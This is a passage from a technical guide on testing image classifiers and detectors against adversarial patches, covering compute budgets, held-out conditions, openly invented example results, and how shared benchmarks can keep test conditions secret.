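| Gradient-free check | 5 | 200 | 5,000 queries | 5.0 |

The total is about 47 million steps, a third of the full grid, even though five conditions get ten times as many steps per image. Running the full attack on all 144 conditions would take 720 million steps.

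The tester can save more by stopping work on an image once a patch has fooled the model, so 47 million is an upper limit. Croce and colleagues do this in RobustBench, where each attack runs only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. Stopping early doesn't change robust accuracy.

A more efficient attack may help too. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) compares a new attack with the one used in RobustBench. On five CIFAR-10 models, the new attack needed about 11 times fewer forward passes and 6 times fewer backward passes, and it found slightly lower robust accuracy. Both attacks changed the whole image, so a tester would have to check whether the new one is also more efficient for patches.

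#### What each saving may miss

The ready-made patches are used to catch bugs and obvious weaknesses before the compute-heavy steps begin. They will miss most failures on held-out conditions, and in this example they are also part of the known set.

Tests that change one property at a time miss failures that need two changes at once. When Kumar and Agarwal added noise to patched images, the targeted attack success rate on a ResNet-50 rose from 7% to between 28% and 30%. Testing patches and noise separately would have missed most of these failures.

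The random combinations come from the 133 conditions that the one-at-a-time test leaves out. If the defense fails under 13 of those conditions, 12 draws have a 73% chance of including at least one of the 13. If it fails under only one, the chance is 9%. A designed set of 16 conditions can be better at finding failures that need just two properties, because it can include every pair of settings at least once.

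The tester could also search the whole grid by repeated halving. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that compared models and attacks this way. The plan was to run every pairing on 10 images, drop the worse half of the submissions, double the number of images and repeat. The tester would instead drop the half of the conditions in which the defense does best. Cutting 144 conditions to nine takes four rounds of 1.44 million steps each, or 5.8 million in total.

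Halving is better than random combinations for finding a defense's worst failure, because it rarely drops severe failures early. Suppose the tester drops a condition in the first round if the model gets at least five of ten images right. A condition with a true accuracy of 10% has a 0.2% chance of being dropped, but one with 35% has a 25% chance. Ten images are too few to estimate the accuracy of the dropped conditions, so random combinations are better for estimating how often a defense fails.

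The shorter attack on the undefended model can overestimate that model's robustness and so understate the benefit of the defense. This matters only where the undefended model's accuracy under attack is well above zero.

The full attack covers only five conditions, so scores for the others may be too high. The tester should choose the three worst held-out conditions, the known patch, and one more held-out condition about which the developer wants to make a positive claim. Without that last condition, the claim would rest on the weaker attack.

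The gradient-free check is meant to reveal when a gradient attack has failed. RobustBench issues a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues describe one model for which the gradient-free attack lowered robust accuracy by over 10 more points. Running that attack with 30 restarts instead of one then lowered robust accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The model's developers had reported 52.4%.

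The location search takes much less computation than trying every position, but the attack may miss an image's weakest spot. The two-pixel grid in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* has 12,544 locations, so sliding one finished patch over 1,000 images would take 12.5 million forward passes, which is more than the number of steps in the one-at-a-time test.

### Reading the invented results

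The next table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for the one-at-a-time test. Clean accuracy is 74% with the defense and 78% without it. The gap is the known score minus the held-out score.

| Condition | Random texture, defended | Attack, undefended | Attack, defended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known:** one 50×50 square, random location | 72 | 2 | 58 | – |
| 25×25 square | 73 | 21 | 61 | −3 |
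| 71×71 square | 70 | 0 | 41 | 17 |
| 100×100 square | 64 | 0 | 19 | 39 |
| 25×100 rectangle | 72 | 3 | 44 | 14 |
| Disc of equal area | 72 | 2 | 57 | 1 |
| Eyeglass-like frame of equal area | 72 | 4 | 49 | 9 |
| Two 35×35 squares | 72 | 2 | 47 | 11 |
| Four 25×25 squares | 72 | 3 | 38 | 20 |
| **Known:** 50×50 square at the border | 73 | 5 | 56 | – |
| **Known:** 50×50 square, searched location | 69 | 0 | 52 | – |

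The mean accuracy under attack is 47%, but accuracy against the largest square is only 19%. Random texture of the same size lowers the defended model's accuracy from 74% to 64%, so covering part of the image accounts for only 10 points of the loss caused by that square.

The defense resists a single 25×25 square well but does much worse against four of them, so small size can't explain the failure. The defense seems to depend on there being only one patch, as there always was in training.

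Accuracy falls by 17 points between the 50×50 and 71×71 squares, but these results don't show whether it falls gradually or drops just above the training size. Testing one more condition, such as a 54×54 square, would help answer that and would take another million steps.

Among the invented random combinations, accuracy is lowest, at 11%, against four small discs at the border with a total area of 5%. Adding the separate losses for discs, four patches and the border predicts 35%, which is 24 points higher. Against two 25×100 rectangles at searched locations, accuracy is 13%, close to the 10% that the separate losses predict.

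The full attack gives these invented accuracies on 500 new images:

| Condition | First attack | Full attack | Gap under full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 50×50 square | 58 | 46 | – |
| Disc of equal area | 57 | 44 | 2 |
| 100×100 square | 19 | 7 | 39 |
| Four discs at the border, 5% in total | 11 | 6 | 40 |
| Two rectangles at searched locations, 10% in total | 13 | 5 | 41 |

In this invented test, the model gets only 3% of the images right in all five conditions. The stronger attack lowers the known score by 12 points but barely changes the gaps. If the tester had run the stronger attack only on the held-out patches, the disc's gap would have looked like 14 points instead of 2.

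#### What the developer may claim

The developer can report that, under an adaptive attack with 10,000 steps per image, the classifier kept an accuracy of 46% against a known 50×50 square and 44% against a disc of the same area. If switching from the square to the disc adds 45 errors among the 500 images and removes 35, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy is −1.5 to 5.5 points. The training therefore carries over well to discs, though accuracy may be a few points lower.

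The developer can't claim that the classifier is "robust to patches covering up to 5% of the image", because it scores only 6% against four discs with that total area. It would be equally wrong to call the defense useless on long rectangles. It scored 44% there under the first attack, compared with 3% for the undefended model, but a claim about rectangles also requires testing with the full attack.

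These accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack could find more failures. They also come from only one trained model. To claim that the training method works, the developer should train at least two more copies with different random seeds and repeat the one-at-a-time test on each, which adds 11 million steps per copy.

### Changes for a detector

For a detector, the tester should set patch sizes relative to the object's bounding box and include locations on and beside the object. The report should give separate results for hiding and appearing attacks. Besides AP50, it should give the share of objects found and the number of false boxes.

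Attacks on detectors more often use universal patches. Optimizing one patch for 100 passes through 1,000 images takes 100,000 steps, so five patches with different random seeds take half as many steps per condition as the image-specific attack on the classifier. The tester should report all five results, not just the strongest.

The detector is another property to vary. In the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues, NutNet slightly lowered the mean AP50 of YOLOv7 but raised that of DDETR from 4.6 to 66.6. That gain is far too large to be explained by the doubts about the undefended averages. Testing two dissimilar detectors is worth doing even though it doubles the number of runs.

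Running time may force further cuts. Segment and Complete was the fastest defense in that benchmark, at 44 milliseconds per image, but 47 million forward passes would still take 24 days if the tester ran them one at a time on one machine.

### A small printed check

Printing every condition would be impractical. For the invented classifier, the tester could print only the known square, the disc, the group of four discs, and a square with random texture. Each of these except the random-texture square needs a new universal patch.

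With ten objects, three distances and three angles, the four items require 360 photographs, plus 90 without a patch. The number of objects matters more than the number of photographs, because results for photographs of the same object tend to be alike. If money is short, the tester should cut angles before objects.

Zheng and colleagues took 540 photographs of 30 printed patches on people, varying the distance, light and angle. That is 18 photographs per patch, and three distances and five light levels make 15 combinations before counting angles. Their data are therefore better for measuring the effect of each factor than the effect of combinations. The defenses did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, so a small test should include frontal views.

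A detector can also be tested on the APRICOT photographs, provided its developers didn't train on them. *PAD* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 2.27% on APRICOT for its defense, which used no patches in training. Segment and Complete's rate was only 0.1 points lower, even though it had trained on APRICOT data. A table with both scores should note that APRICOT is a held-out test only for PAD.

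### Keeping a shared benchmark's threats unseen

A developer who designs the final test for their own defense may unconsciously choose patches that suit it. A shared benchmark avoids this, but once it is public, other developers can tune their defenses to it.

#### An open benchmark

RobustBench is the clearest example of an open benchmark. New entries need a public paper and a copy of the trained model, and the organizers rerun the standard attack themselves. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and a separate leaderboard column lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

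The organizers make the results easy to reproduce by using a fixed, public set of 5,000 ImageNet images, which Pintor and colleagues also used for ImageNet-Patch. When Croce and colleagues repeated the attack with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 points. Different software versions changed clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, so Croce and colleagues fixed the versions too.

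Every developer knows the images and the attacks, which is a weakness for a test on unseen patches. *RobustBench* mentions patches as a possible extension, but if it only added a public set of patches, developers would know those too.

RobustBench also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random outputs, and models that run an optimization for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that standard attacks can't test such models reliably. A patch benchmark with the same rules would exclude DIFFender, whose outputs are random, and find-and-erase methods with hard thresholds would be borderline. It would be better to accept these defenses but mark their scores as provisional until someone builds an adaptive attack for each.

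#### Secret conditions

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest with a secret final test. Participants got 1,000 images for development, and the organizers used 5,000 new ones for the final scores. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew the allowed attack strength at random from four values. A patch benchmark could draw the size, shape and number of patches in the same way.

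That contest tested only transfer attacks, because the attacks couldn't query the defenses. It also ranked defenses by their average accuracy over all attacks. The winner averaged 95.3% but had only 11.8% accuracy against its worst attack, while the defense with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, came 24th. Secret conditions would not have prevented this, because it resulted from ranking by the average.

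Results from a contest in another field suggest why testing against a public attack isn't enough. *Designing an attack-defense game* (2023) describes a competition on models of financial transactions in which teams improved their defenses against a known baseline attack. Against other teams' attacks, the defended models scored close to the baselines. Transactions aren't images, and part of the improvement against the known attack came from better results on clean data, but overfitting to that attack would produce this pattern.

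Keeping test conditions secret becomes less effective if developers can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the organizers test each on 1,000 images. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.6 points above the true accuracy. Organizers should therefore give feedback only on public practice conditions and score each developer's chosen version once on the secret conditions.

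#### Renewal

In the rules for their 2018 contest, Brendel and colleagues planned to use different secret images in each evaluation round and keep 500 untouched images for the final. Models had to give the same answer every time and could not remember earlier images, which stopped them from recognizing an attacked photograph whose clean version they had already seen.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no end date, in which attackers would have full access to every defense. The organizers would publish successful attacks each week, and new defenses would have to withstand all earlier ones. The main prize would go to the first defense to survive for 90 days. Brown and colleagues expected a fixed set of attacks to attract defenses that worked only against those attacks.

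For patches, organizers could publish the attack code and the range of possible test conditions but keep the exact list of conditions secret. Before submissions close, they would publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. After each round, they would release the list, the patches and the result for every image. Anyone could then reproduce the scores, and teams could use the released conditions to practice for the next round.

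New conditions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. Organizers should keep the submitted models and rerun some of them in each new round. If an old model's score drops from 40% to 30%, the new test is harder.

Developers may respond by training on many patch sizes and shapes. That would be good, but it would make the secret patches less novel to the defenses. The organizers should therefore publish the share of attacks each defense had already been trained on, as Dai and colleagues do.

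#### Who runs the attacks, and what it costs

The organizers should run the attacks themselves, using the same code and effort on every submitted model, because developers have little reason to look hard for failures in their own defenses. For unusual defenses, the organizers could offer outside attackers a small prize for lowering the published accuracy.

The computing required is a serious obstacle. Dai and colleagues ran 2,880 evaluations for their benchmark and named running time as its main limitation. To save time, they dropped two of the four attacks in RobustBench's standard set, and they tested only on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues had $65,000 of donated computing for their contest. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the contest drew about 2,000 submissions. Running the reduced patch test on 2,000 submissions would take 94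 billion attack steps.

A speed limit helps more than almost any other rule. Brendel and colleagues allowed a model 40 milliseconds per image. At that speed, 47 million forward passes take 22 machine-days. Testing twenty defenses would take a little over four days on 100 machines, the number Kurakin and colleagues used. Brown and colleagues proposed a looser limit of one minute per image. At that speed, the same test would take 89 years for one defense. However, a strict limit excludes slow defenses such as PAD, which may still be useful where speed doesn't matter.

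A yearly round with about 20 finalists therefore seems feasible. Organizers could choose the finalists by testing entries against ready-made patches and short adaptive attacks, but this first stage may favor defenses that only block weak attacks. To check for this, they should also run the full test on a few randomly chosen defenses that were eliminated. If those do as well as the finalists, the first stage is not selecting the strongest defenses.

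### Checklist

A small team should be able to meet the minimum for most classifiers.

| Part of the test | Minimum | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Known set | A dated record, written before the attacks begin | An outsider chooses the final conditions after the defense is frozen |
| Sizes | The known size, one smaller and two larger | Another size just above the known range |
| Shapes and numbers | A long rectangle, another new shape and a split patch, all with the known area | All the equal-area masks, plus a series that adds full-size patches |
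| Locations | Several random tries per image, with border positions reported separately | A location search for each image |
| Combinations | A few random draws | Every pair of settings, or halving over the full grid |
| Attack | An adaptive attack, tuned for each mask and run with equal effort | Gradient-free attacks, planted patches and outside attackers |
| Full effort | The known patch, the worst held-out patch and every patch behind a positive claim | Every held-out condition |
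| Controls | Clean accuracy, random or gray patches, and an attacked undefended model | Both random and gray patches, with and without the defense |
| Images | At least 500 that played no part in tuning | New images for the worst conditions |
| Training runs | One, with claims limited to that model | Three or more, all reported |
| Results | Both scores behind each gap, the worst condition, and intervals | Public code, patches and results for every image |
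| Printed check | None for purely digital claims; several objects and a random patch for physical ones | More objects, distances and lighting conditions |
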